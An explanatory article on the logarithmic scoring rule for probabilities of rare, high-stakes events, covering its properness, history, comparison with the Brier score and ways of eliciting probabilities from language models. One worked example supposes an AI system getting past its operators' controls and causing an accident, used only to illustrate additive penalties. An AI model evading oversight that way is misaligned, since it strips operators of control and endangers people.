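# The logarithmic score for AI systems' probabilities of rare events

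## What is being scored when an AI system states a probability?

The logarithmic score grades forecasts stated as probabilities. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, whether the event happened or not. The statistician I. J. Good suggested the formula in 1952, and weather forecasters and machine-learning researchers use it today.

On average, a forecaster gets the lowest penalty by reporting the probability it believes. The penalty also has no upper limit. If an event happens, the penalty is larger the closer the forecast was to zero, and it is infinite if the forecast was exactly zero. The lack of a limit seldom matters for forecasts of rain or elections, because few sensible ones are near zero, but nearly all sensible forecasts of rare disasters are.

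People have started to ask AI systems about rare disasters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the chance of catastrophes such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. One option was to have a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots, trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) take the role of the expert and supply the probabilities. Some participants were uneasy because the method was new and had been little validated. Others wanted to test it because people who know both AI and the relevant area of risk are scarce and their time is expensive.

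### The parts of a scored forecast

A forecaster states a probability, *p*, for a yes-or-no event, such as a particular AI system causing a serious accident within the next twelve months. This stated probability is also called the report. The forecaster may also have a belief, *q*, which is the probability the forecaster really holds. The report can differ from the belief because of caution, carelessness or a wish to please. In worked examples, *q* is also the true frequency of the event.

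When the twelve months are over, someone has to record officially whether the accident happened, a step forecasters call the resolution. The outcome, *y*, is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a penalty from the reported probability, *p*, and the outcome. It doesn't use the belief, *q*, because nobody can look up a belief.

Some probabilities cannot be scored. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. No scoring rule can grade these answers, because the question has no deadline after which someone could record a "no", and a "yes" might leave nobody to record it.

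Researchers disagree about whether a language model has any belief behind the probability it reports. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that it is at least plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive and warn that the usual ways of measuring such confidence may fail even if it exists. Kauk says bluntly that "model outputs are not beliefs". One can compute the penalty either way, since one can score even a program that prints the same figure every day. But the dispute matters for the claim that the rule rewards honesty. A rule can reward a system for reporting its degree of belief *q* only if the system has one, or if something else can serve as *q*, such as the probability that the system's information best supports.

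### Where a model's number comes from

Researchers have to choose how to get a probability *p* from a language model, and most take the figure in its written answer. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "I estimate a 20% chance". Here the forecast is 0.2.

For rare events, the required answer format can distort the probability a model states. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models for the probabilities of various stock-price movements, to four decimal places. That was precise enough for their purpose, but a model whose probability for an event was one in a million would have had to write either 0.0000 or 0.0001. Under the logarithmic score, the first answer would incur an infinite penalty if the event occurred, and the second would overstate the probability a hundredfold.

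The written figures also contradict one another. In one particularly bad case, Andrews and Sarkar got 40% and 38.33% for two ranges of returns that do not overlap, but 81.67% for the two ranges together, when the sum is 78.33%. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, made such contradictions worse. An error of three percentage points does little harm to a forecast of 40%, but it would be about thirty times as large as a true probability of 0.1%. These experiments do not show how large the errors are for probabilities that small.

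A researcher can also use the probabilities from which the model generates its text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and then draws one. Keeling and Street give the example of asking a model whether the statement "Fincher directed Fight Club" is true or false. If the model assigns 75% to the token "True", the researcher takes 75% as its confidence in the statement. This avoids the rounding problem, since the model can assign a token a very small probability without writing the number out.

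The probability a model assigns to a word can be mistaken for the probability of an event. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" every time, with a token probability of almost 1, and asking for a *fair* coin barely changed this. When told to roll a die, GPT-4.1 answered "4" with a token probability of 0.96, whereas the probability with a real die is one in six. These prompts had the models act out a chance event, which is a different task from judging whether a statement is true, so the result does not show that the true-or-false method fails. It does show that readers need to check what a token stands for in a given prompt before treating its probability as a forecast.

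Language models choose tokens at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question, and researchers often average over several runs. Kauk ran every query five times. Single answers had a reliability of 0.54 and averages of five had a reliability of 0.85, on a scale where 1 means that chance plays no part in the differences between answers. Andrews and Sarkar gained much less from averaging. Their main test model gave identical answers in all five passes 95% of the time, and averaging cannot remove an error that the model makes on every run.

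A single larger value can dominate an average of very small probabilities. If four runs give one in a million and a fifth gives 1%, the mean is 0.2%, about two thousand times the figure that most of the runs produced. Some researchers count answers instead. If a model names David Fincher as the director in 95 of 100 trials, they infer a confidence of about 95%. But 100 trials cannot produce an estimate between zero and 1%. Estimating a probability of one in a million would take something like a million runs. Fewer runs would usually give an estimate of zero, which a forecaster under the logarithmic score must never report.

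The score applies to a whole procedure, made up of the model, the prompt, the method of getting a probability from the model, and any averaging, so two teams that start from the same model can get different scores.

### The logarithmic and Brier penalties

The logarithmic score is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Machine-learning researchers call this score binary cross-entropy. Because it uses natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Roulston's *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. “ignorance”* uses base 2 instead, which gives a score in bits, each worth about 0.69 nats. Other authors drop the minus sign, so that higher is better.

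Roulston explains the bits with an example in which one person observes the weather and sends reports to another in a closed room, using a code that both have designed around the forecast. An efficient code uses short messages for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes. The penalty is the length of the message for the outcome that occurred. For an outcome with a stated probability of one in a million, this is about 20 bits, the same surprise as twenty heads in a row from a fair coin. An outcome with a stated probability of zero has no message, which is why the penalty is infinite if it occurs.

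The usual alternative is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, (*p* − *y*)², and it cannot exceed 1. The table gives both penalties for three small values of *p*.

| Stated probability | Logarithmic penalty if the event happens (nats) | Logarithmic penalty if it does not (nats) | Brier penalty if the event happens | Brier penalty if it does not |
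|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.000001 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000000000001 |

A tail miss is the occurrence of an event that the forecaster thought very improbable. Each time the forecaster divides the reported probability by ten, the logarithmic penalty for a tail miss grows by 2.3 nats. Lowering the reported probability from 0.1% to one in a million doubles this penalty. The same change adds only 0.002 to the Brier penalty, which is already close to its maximum when the reported probability is 1%. Both rules are still strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report minimizes the forecaster's expected penalty.

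A low average penalty is little evidence of skill by itself. A forecaster who answers 0.1% to every question about freak accidents will receive a penalty of only 0.001 nats almost every time, without any skill. The Brier score has the same limitation. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that someone who always reports the correct base rate (how often events of that kind happen) has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on coin-toss questions and 0.0475 on questions about events with a 5% chance. This difference comes entirely from the questions, so scores can be fairly compared only between forecasters who answered the same ones.

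### Calibration and the hundred cardinals

Many people would instead judge a forecaster by its calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events to which it gave a probability of about 10% happen. Researchers usually measure this by sorting forecasts into bins by stated probability and comparing the probabilities in each bin with how often the events happened. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can be well calibrated and still know almost nothing.

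Paleka and colleagues show this with a papal election in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope and forecasters give a probability for each. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. All 100 forecasts fall in the same bin and one comes true, so the calibration is perfect. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the other 95, and one of the front-runners wins. One of the five forecasts in the 10% bin comes true, a rate of 20%, and none in the 0.5% bin do. The second forecaster's calibration is visibly worse, even though their forecasts were a better guide to who would become pope.

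Part of the problem is that a single election is a tiny sample. With one winner, the observed frequency in the 10% bin can only be 20% or zero. If there were many elections and front-runners won half of them, the observed frequencies in the bins would be about 10% and 0.5%, and both forecasters would be well calibrated. More data would therefore show that the informed forecaster was well calibrated, but not which forecaster was more useful.

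The logarithmic score distinguishes the flat forecast from the informed one. The flat forecast's penalties over all 100 questions total 5.6 nats, whoever wins. The informed forecast's total 3.2 nats if a front-runner wins and 6.3 if an outsider does. The informed forecast therefore has the lower average penalty if front-runners win more than about 22% of the time. If they win half the elections, its average is about 4.7 nats.

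Robert Prevost was an outsider when the cardinals elected him Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, and the result surprised bettors in online markets (CNN, 2025). Bettors on Polymarket had given him a chance of around 1% and the favourite, Pietro Parolin, 28% (CoinDesk, 2025). Their logarithmic penalty was 4.6 nats on Prevost and 0.33 nats on Parolin. A forecast of 1% for every candidate would have received the same penalty on Prevost but only about 0.01 nats on Parolin, so it would have scored better on these two names while using no information about the candidates. One such result is weak evidence against the bettors' method, since an event with a 1% chance should happen one time in a hundred.

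### Rare and high-stakes events

Bettors lose some money when an event in the Vatican surprises them, but "high-stakes" refers to something much worse. California's statute on advanced AI, SB 53, provides a usable threshold. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) summarises it, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and if one incident involving a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The earlier example then becomes a question that someone could resolve: will this system cause an incident of that size within the next twelve months?

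"Rare" means a probability of about 1% or less for the question as asked, so whether an event is rare depends on which systems and what period the question covers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, reports a median expert forecast of 62% that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, was 70%. Spread evenly over the years, 62% comes to about 4% a year for all the AI in the world. If a hundred equally dangerous systems shared that risk, each would carry about 0.04% a year, or one chance in 2,500. The real risk is surely spread less evenly, but an event that most experts expect can still be very improbable for one system in one year.

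Suppose the true probability of an accident in some system is 0.1% a year, and one forecaster reports 0.1% while another reports one in a million. In 999 years out of 1,000 there is no accident, and the second forecaster, who was wrong by a factor of a thousand, gets the lower penalty by a thousandth of a nat. In the remaining year the second forecaster's penalty is 13.8 nats and the first's is 6.9. A scoring rule has to make that one year outweigh the other 999 by the right amount, so that neither understating the danger nor overstating it to be safe does better on average than reporting 0.1%.

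## Why does the logarithmic score make honest reporting the best policy?

If exactly one accident occurs in 1,000 years, a forecaster who reports 0.1% every year receives a total penalty of 7.9 nats, while one who reports one in a million every year receives 13.8. Calculus shows that 0.1% gives the lowest total penalty of any constant report.

### The best report

A forecaster with belief *q* expects to pay −ln *p* with probability *q*, and −ln(1 − *p*) with probability 1 − *q*. The expected penalty for reporting *p* is therefore

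−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

Differentiating with respect to *p* gives the slope:

−*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The denominator is positive for every *p* between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as *p* − *q*. The expected penalty therefore falls as *p* increases up to *q* and rises after that. Its only minimum is at *p* = *q*, as strict properness requires. Reporting exactly 0 or 1 cannot do better, because a forecaster with any doubt would then expect an infinite penalty.

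If the forecaster raises the reported probability *p* by a tiny amount ε, this lowers the penalty by about ε/*p* if the event happens and raises it by about ε/(1 − *p*) if it does not. When the report is honest (*p* = *q*), the expected reduction is *q* × ε/*q* = ε, and the expected increase is (1 − *q*) × ε/(1 − *q*), which is also ε. The expected reduction and increase therefore cancel however small *q* is. As an event gets rarer, the logarithm gets steeper in exact proportion, which gives the one bad year the right weight against the 999 quiet ones.

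### Entropy and the cost of misreporting

Even an honest forecaster should expect some penalty. Setting *p* = *q* in the formula leaves −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), which is called entropy and measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest for a 50% chance, at 0.69 nats, and is only 0.00791 nats for a 0.1% chance. Only better information can remove this part of the penalty.

Whatever the forecaster pays on top of the entropy is the excess expected penalty:

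*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Statisticians call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when *p* = *q* and positive for every other report. In the earlier example of an observer sending coded weather messages, entropy is the average message length under the best possible code, and the divergence is the extra average length from designing the code around the wrong forecast.

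The table shows this calculation for a belief of 0.1%. Its second and third columns show how much each kind of year contributes to the average.

| Stated probability | From years with an accident (nats) | From years without (nats) | Expected penalty (nats) | Excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00921 | 0.00010 | 0.00931 | 0.00140 |
| 0.1% (honest) | 0.00691 | 0.00100 | 0.00791 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.00461 | 0.01004 | 0.01465 | 0.00674 |

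Suppose the true probability of an accident is 0.1% a year. Reporting 0.01% lowers the expected penalty from accident-free years by 0.0009 nats a year, but raises the expected penalty from accidents by 0.0023. Reporting 1% lowers the expected penalty from accidents by the same 0.0023, but raises the expected penalty from accident-free years by 0.0090. Both reports increase the total expected penalty, and here the tenfold overstatement increases it more.

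Roulston offers a way to turn these small numbers into money. Suppose a gambler divides all their wealth between the possible outcomes at a casino that sets fair odds from its own forecast. To make that wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, the gambler should bet on each outcome a fraction equal to the probability they assign it, a strategy known as Kelly betting. With each bet, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth then changes by the casino's logarithmic penalty minus the gambler's. If the gambler correctly believes that the yearly chance of an accident is 0.1% and the casino has set its odds at 0.01%, an accident multiplies the gambler's wealth by ten, and each quiet year shrinks it by about 0.09%. After 1,000 years with one accident, the gambler has about four times the original stake because the casino misstated the probability.

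### A penalty that rewards reporting zero

A simpler penalty would be the distance between the report and the outcome, which is 1 − *p* if the event happens and *p* if it doesn't. For a forecaster who believes the event has probability *q*, the expected penalty is *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*. This is a straight line in *p*, so its lowest point is at one end. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching exercises, asks students to show that the best report is therefore 0 for any belief below one half and 1 for any belief above it. With a belief of 0.1%, the expected penalty is 0.001 for reporting zero and almost exactly twice that for reporting honestly. A forecaster minimizing this penalty would report zero for a disaster they believed had a 0.1% chance, and also for one they believed had a 49% chance.

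The same fault affects a reward equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that this reward is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". They also give an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, which checks only whether the outcome the forecaster thought most likely happened. Under this rule, every report below 50% for a yes-or-no event counts as a "no", so someone who believes the probability is 0.1% loses nothing by reporting zero or 40% instead.

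### From the weather bureau to a theorem

The worry about misreporting came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because predicting a forecast's score is often easier than predicting the weather. Brier's remedy was the squared penalty, summed over all possible outcomes, which for rain or no rain is twice the Brier score defined above. In Brier's example, ten forecasts scored 0.19 when it rained on three of the ten occasions, whereas forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier warned that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" by giving only probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them.

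It is less clear whether Brier proved this. In *Convexity and incentive design* (lecture notes, 2019), the economist KC Border remarks that people generally credit Brier with the first strictly proper score, but finds the argument hard to follow. Brier stated that a forecaster who must give the same forecast every time does best by giving the observed frequencies. The same algebra, with beliefs in place of frequencies, proves that Brier's score is strictly proper.

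I. J. Good approached the problem through decision theory. In a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, published the next year as *Rational Decisions* (reprinted in 1992), Good suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. Border credits Good with proving that the logarithmic score is strictly proper.

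The computer scientist John McCarthy then asked what all such rules have in common. McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and the payment has to make the weatherman reveal what he really thinks. According to Border, McCarthy's 1956 paper stated the general answer without a proof. The mathematician Andrew Gleason pointed out an error in the paper about the case with only two possible kinds of weather. McCarthy admitted in the letter that he had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what was wrong.

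Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, also looked for ways to mark school tests in which students state a probability for each answer, so that only honest probabilities maximise the expected mark. For questions with two answers, Shuford and colleagues found a method that generates a "virtually inexhaustible number" of suitable rules.

Leonard Savage's 1971 paper made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability. Savage died on 1 November 1971, before the paper came out in December, according to Sono's commentary on its last section, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006). The paper drew on at least ten years of discussion with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In the same year, Hendrickson and Buehler extended McCarthy's result to forecasts of continuous quantities, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation*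 (2025) credits Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 journal article, the published version of their 2005 report, with completing it.

### One curve for every honest rule

Researchers eventually proved that every proper score comes from a convex function, and that every convex function (under some technical conditions) yields a proper score. For a yes-or-no event, you can see why by drawing a picture.

On a graph of expected penalty against the forecaster's belief *q*, each possible report *p* gives a straight line, because the expected penalty is *q* times the penalty if the event happens plus (1 − *q*) times the penalty if it doesn't. An honest forecaster's expected penalty at each belief forms a curve on the same graph. If honesty is the best policy, none of the lines dips below this curve, and the line for report *p* touches it where *q* = *p*. Every line is therefore a tangent, and a curve that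 lies beneath all its tangents is concave, like an arch. Gneiting and Raftery count scores as rewards, which flips the curve and makes it convex.

The construction also runs backwards. Draw any arch *H* without straight stretches, lay a tangent against it at *p*, and read off its heights at the two edges. They are

*H*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*H*′(*p*) if the event happens, and *H*(*p*) − *pH*′(*p*) if it does not,

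where *H*′ is the slope of the arch. These two penalties make a strictly proper score. The vertical gap between the tangent at *p* and the arch at *q* is the excess expected penalty for reporting *p* while believing *q*.

The logarithmic score's arch is the entropy curve, and its gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The tangent at 0.1% has a height of 0.001 at the left edge and 6.9 at the right edge, which are the two penalties for that report. The Brier score's arch is *p*(1 − *p*), and its gap is (*p* − *q*)². The logarithmic score's penalty is unlimited because the entropy curve is vertical at the left-hand corner, so tangents close to that corner can reach the right edge at any height. The Brier arch is never steeper than 1, which limits its penalty. If an arch has a straight stretch, all the reports along it share one tangent, and the forecaster has no reason to choose between them.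 This happens with the rule that checks only the most likely outcome, whose arch is two straight lines, like a tent.

### What singles out the logarithm

Other scores also make honest reporting the best policy, so honesty alone is no reason to choose the logarithm. The usual further argument is that the logarithmic score is local, meaning that the penalty depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. If there are at least three possible outcomes, it is the only strictly proper score with this property, apart from changes of scale and added constants. Shuford and colleagues proved this for smooth penalty functions.

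The proof uses the same balancing argument as before. Let *f*(*p*) be the penalty when an outcome with stated probability *p* occurs, and let *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ be the probabilities the forecaster believes. Starting from the honest report, moving a tiny probability ε from the second outcome to the first changes the expected penalty by ε(*q*₁*f*′(*q*₁) − *q*₂*f*′(*q*₂)). If honest reporting is best, this change must be zero, so *q*₁*f*′(*q*₁) = *q*₂*f*′(*q*₂). Because the third outcome can take up the remaining probability, this holds for any two positive numbers *q*₁ and *q*₂ with a sum below 1. Hence *x* times *f*′(*x*) is the same constant for every *x*, and only a multiple of the logarithm has that property. *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) showed that the result holds without assuming that *f* is smooth.

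The argument from locality fails when there are only two outcomes. The second probability must be 1 − *q*, so the condition compares *f*′ at *q* only with *f*′ at 1 − *q*. Many functions satisfy it, including the Brier penalty, (1 − *x*)². Every yes-or-no score is trivially local, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. McCutcheon constructs a strictly proper yes-or-no penalty that jumps at one third and two thirds. Locality therefore gives no reason to prefer the logarithm for a question like "will this system cause an accident within twelve months?"

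For forecasts with more than two outcomes, people disagree about whether locality is desirable. McCutcheon argues for it with an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Both may be biased. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%, but Amy gives "tails, then a six" 10% and Beatrice gives it 15%. The coin lands heads. Summed over the three outcomes, the Brier penalty is 0.140 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice, so Amy does worse because of her probabilities for a die roll that didn't happen. Both get 0.36 nats under the logarithmic score.

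The philosopher J. M. Joyce has defended a conflicting principle, that if two different forecasts are equally inaccurate, the forecast halfway between them should count as more accurate than either. Suppose a third forecaster had swapped Amy's probabilities for the two tails outcomes. Beatrice's forecast lies halfway between Amy's and the third forecaster's, so it is the most accurate of the three by Joyce's principle, but all three get the same penalty under the logarithmic score. McCutcheon replies that moving between these forecasts takes nobody closer to or further from what happened. That seems right for the coin and the die, but it is less convincing when outcomes have a natural order. If an accident kills 51 people, a forecaster who expected between 40 and 50 deaths was nearly right but gets no credit for this under the logarithmic score. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric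 scientists have for this reason proposed scores that take into account how far a forecast was from the outcome.

The logarithm also turns products into sums, which matters for rare events because a very small probability is often a product of larger ones. Suppose an accident requires an AI system to get past its operators' controls (10%), then reach some critical equipment (5% if it gets past the controls), and then do serious damage (20% if it reaches the equipment). The probability of the whole sequence is 0.1%. If it happens, the penalties for the three steps are 2.3, 3.0 and 1.6 nats, which add up to 6.9, the penalty for the whole sequence.

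Brier penalties do not add up in this way, so the ranking of two forecasters can depend on whether events are scored separately or jointly. In McCutcheon's example, one forecaster gives rain a 1/2 chance in both New York and Tokyo. The other gives it a 1/3 chance in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo, and both treat the two cities as independent. It rains in both. The second forecaster has the lower Brier total when each city is scored separately, 0.484 against 0.500, but the first has the lower score when the forecasts cover the four possible combinations of weather, 0.750 against 0.844. The logarithmic totals are 1.39 nats for the first forecaster and 1.32 for the second under either method, so the second ranks ahead in both cases.

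Additivity also saves labour. A knockout tournament with 64 players can unfold in 2⁶³ ways, too many for anyone to write down a probability for each. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster can instead give a probability for each of the 63 matches as it comes up, and the penalties add up to the penalty for the whole tournament. Statisticians use the score for joint forecasts today. *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process* (Montcho, Rue and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models of where events occur on a map. Other researchers use this type of model for earthquakes and wildfires.

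Unlike locality, additivity can favour the logarithmic score even when each step is a yes-or-no question, provided that the steps belong to a larger forecast whose total penalty should not depend on how it was divided. Additivity applies to the exact sequence of outcomes that occurred. If the system in the example gets past the controls and then fails to reach the equipment, the step-by-step penalties add up to 2.4 nats. A single question about whether an accident happened would give a penalty of 0.001 nats, because the answer "no" doesn't show how close the accident came.

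### An honest report of a mistaken belief

So far the belief *q* has also been the true frequency, but properness concerns only the belief. Suppose that accidents happen in 0.1% of years and a forecaster sincerely believes the figure is 0.01%. The forecaster expects an average penalty of 0.00102 nats but will actually average 0.00931, about nine times as much. Reporting 0.1% would reduce the actual average to 0.00791. But under the forecaster's belief, that change would raise the expected penalty from 0.00102 to 0.00169, so the score gives the forecaster an incentive to keep reporting a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten.

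A better-informed forecaster will have a lower average penalty in the long run, which gives forecasters some reason to learn more, but this reason can be weak when the event is rare. Suppose a forecaster who believes the risk of an accident is 0.1% could order an inspection, with a 10% chance of finding a fault that puts the risk at 1% and a 90% chance of ruling an accident out. The inspection would lower the expected penalty by 0.0023 nats, from 0.0079 to 0.0056, so it will not pay for itself unless each nat is worth a great deal of money.

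McCarthy also considered how a client could get the weatherman to make every observation that the client would think worth its cost. His solution amounts to selling the weatherman the business, so that he bears its gains and losses, and adding a fair side bet on the weather. The letter to Shubik adds that this may fail if the contractor cannot afford to buy the business, and few forecasters could take on the losses from an accident that costs over $1 billion.

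## How does the logarithmic score weigh errors about rare events, compared with other scores?

Under both the logarithmic and Brier scores, a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. The scores differ in how much any other report increases that penalty, and the difference is largest for rare events.

### One miss and the long-run average

When the true probability of an accident is 0.1% a year, a tenfold understatement raises the average logarithmic loss by 0.0014 nats a year, and a tenfold overstatement raises it by 0.0067. In a year with an accident, the order is reversed, and the overstatement scores better than even an honest report: the loss is 9.2 nats for a report of 0.01%, 6.9 for an honest report of 0.1% and 4.6 for a report of 1%.

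The same pattern holds for any small *q*. If the report is wrong by a factor *m*, and is itself still small, the average costs are approximately

*q*(ln *m* − 1 + 1/*m*) for understating, and *q*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) for overstating.

The ln *m* terms come from the years with an accident, when dividing the reported probability by *m* adds ln *m* to the penalty and multiplying it by *m* subtracts ln *m*. The other terms come from the quiet years, when the penalty is very nearly equal to the reported probability. Understating lowers that penalty from *q* to *q*/*m*, and overstating raises it from *q* to *mq*. If *q* is 0.1%, a tenfold overstatement is 0.9 percentage points too high, while a tenfold understatement is only 0.09 points too low. This difference affects the penalty in almost every year, because almost all years are quiet.

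On average, the logarithmic score penalizes overstating a rare event's probability more than understating it by the same factor, and the ratio between the two penalties grows with the error. The penalty for overstating is 1.6 times as large when the error is a factor of two, 4.8 times for a factor of ten, and 26 times for a factor of a hundred. A forecaster would have to understate a risk about 2,200-fold to incur the same average penalty as overstating it tenfold. Anyone who chooses the logarithmic score because it discourages forecasters from playing down disasters is probably thinking of the penalty in the single case where a disaster happens after a low forecast, rather than the average.

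The Brier score has the same asymmetry in a more extreme form. Its average excess penalty over the honest report is (*p* − *q*)², or 0.00000081 for the report of 0.01% and 0.000081 for the report of 1%, a ratio of 100. Even in a year with an accident, the Brier penalties for these two reports and the honest one differ by less than 0.02.

For comparison, giving a fair coin a 55% chance of heads incurs an average penalty of 0.0050 nats under the logarithmic score, between three and four times the penalty for the tenfold understatement of the accident risk. Under the Brier score, the coin error incurs a penalty of 0.0025, about 3,100 times that for the understatement. This difference between the scores grows as the event gets rarer. If the true probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the logarithmic penalty for a tenfold error falls by a factor of a thousand and the Brier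 penalty by a factor of a million.

Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, objects that the Brier score hardly changes in response to small changes in a forecast that matter a great deal when the event is rare. Benedetti also shows that for single events the Brier score is equivalent to a second-order approximation of the logarithmic score. The approximation is good near an even chance. For small errors, the excess expected logarithmic penalty is about (*p* − *q*)²/(2*q*(1 − *q*)), which is twice the corresponding Brier penalty when *q* is one half and about 500 times it when *q* is 0.1%. Benedetti's argument for the logarithmic score starts from strict properness, locality and additivity, the three properties already discussed.

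### Scores as averages over decisions

A theorem about proper scores relates them exactly to the decisions people make using forecasts. Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion in damage, and a precaution costing $100,000 a year would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if the annual probability of an accident is above $100,000 divided by $1 billion, or one in 10,000, which is the user's decision threshold, *c*. Users with more expensive precautions have higher thresholds.

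If the damage from the accident counts as 1 and the price of the precaution is *c*, a user who relies on a forecast *p* takes the precaution when *p* is above *c*. If the user takes no precaution and the accident happens, the avoidable loss is the damage minus the price, or 1 − *c*. If the user takes the precaution and no accident happens, the avoidable loss is the price, *c*.

Now imagine many users with different thresholds, all relying on the same forecast, and let *w*(*c*) be the weight given to those with threshold *c*. If the accident happens, every user with a threshold above *p* was unprepared. If it does not, every user with a threshold below *p* paid for nothing. The total losses are

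The penalty for a forecast of *p* is ∫ (1 − *c*) *w*(*c*) d*c* from *p* to 1 if the event happens, and ∫ *c* *w*(*c*) d*c* from 0 to *p* if it does not.

These two totals make a proper score, which is strictly proper if the weight is positive at essentially every threshold. Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score is a weighted sum of this kind. Shuford and colleagues gave the result for smooth scores in 1966, and Schervish gave the general version in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Buja, Stuetzle and Shen interpreted it in terms of the costs of false alarms and misses in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (2005).

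A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) gives the logarithmic score. The table shows the total weight in successive ranges of thresholds.

| Users' thresholds | Total logarithmic weight | Total Brier weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 2.30 | 0.00018 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 2.30 | 0.0018 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 2.31 | 0.018 |
| 1% to 10% | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| 10% to 50% | 2.20 | 0.80 |

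The logarithmic score gives about the same weight to each tenfold range of users' thresholds near zero. Dividing the reported probability by ten leaves the users in one more range unprepared, so the penalty for a tail miss grows by 2.3 nats. The Brier score gives users with thresholds below 1% only 1% of the total weight, so lowering the report from 1% to one in a million hardly changes the penalty for a miss.

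Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weight as describing the decisions one person will face, instead of those faced by a crowd of users. The weight at *c* is the chance that the person will face a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes they expect. The Brier score suits someone who will be offered a bet at a random price, with stakes that don't depend on the price. The logarithmic score suits someone whose important decisions mostly have thresholds close to 0 or 1. Levinstein's third example is the spherical score, whose penalty is 1 − *r*/√(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²), where *r* is the probability given to the actual outcome. Its weight is 2.8 times as high at 50% as at zero, so it suits decisions that depend on whether an event is more likely than not, and it is even less suitable for rare events than the Brier score.

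Levinstein also doubts that the logarithmic weight is right all the way down to zero. For the risk that a house burns down within a year, the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, since a person with a 1% risk would pay much more for insurance. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million doesn't matter in practice to a homeowner, yet it has the same logarithmic weight as any other tenfold step. How far down the weight should go depends on the stakes. A threshold of one in a million corresponds to a precaution costing 50 cents for a loss of $500,000, $1,000 for a loss of $1 billion, and $1 million for a loss of $1 trillion. A government might face a decision of that last size.

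### A user who should act at one in 10,000

A wrong report *p* misleads only the users whose thresholds lie between *p* and the true probability *q*, because everyone else takes the same action as they would have taken on *q*. A misled user with threshold *c* has an expected loss equal to the distance between *c* and *q*. Adding up these distances, each multiplied by the weight *w*(*c*), gives the excess expected penalty for the report.

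If the true probability of an accident is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, the $100,000 precaution is worth taking because it prevents an expected $500,000 of damage a year. When one forecaster reports one in 50,000, the user does nothing and is $400,000 a year worse off on average. Another forecaster reports 1%, which is twenty times too high, but the user rightly takes the precaution.

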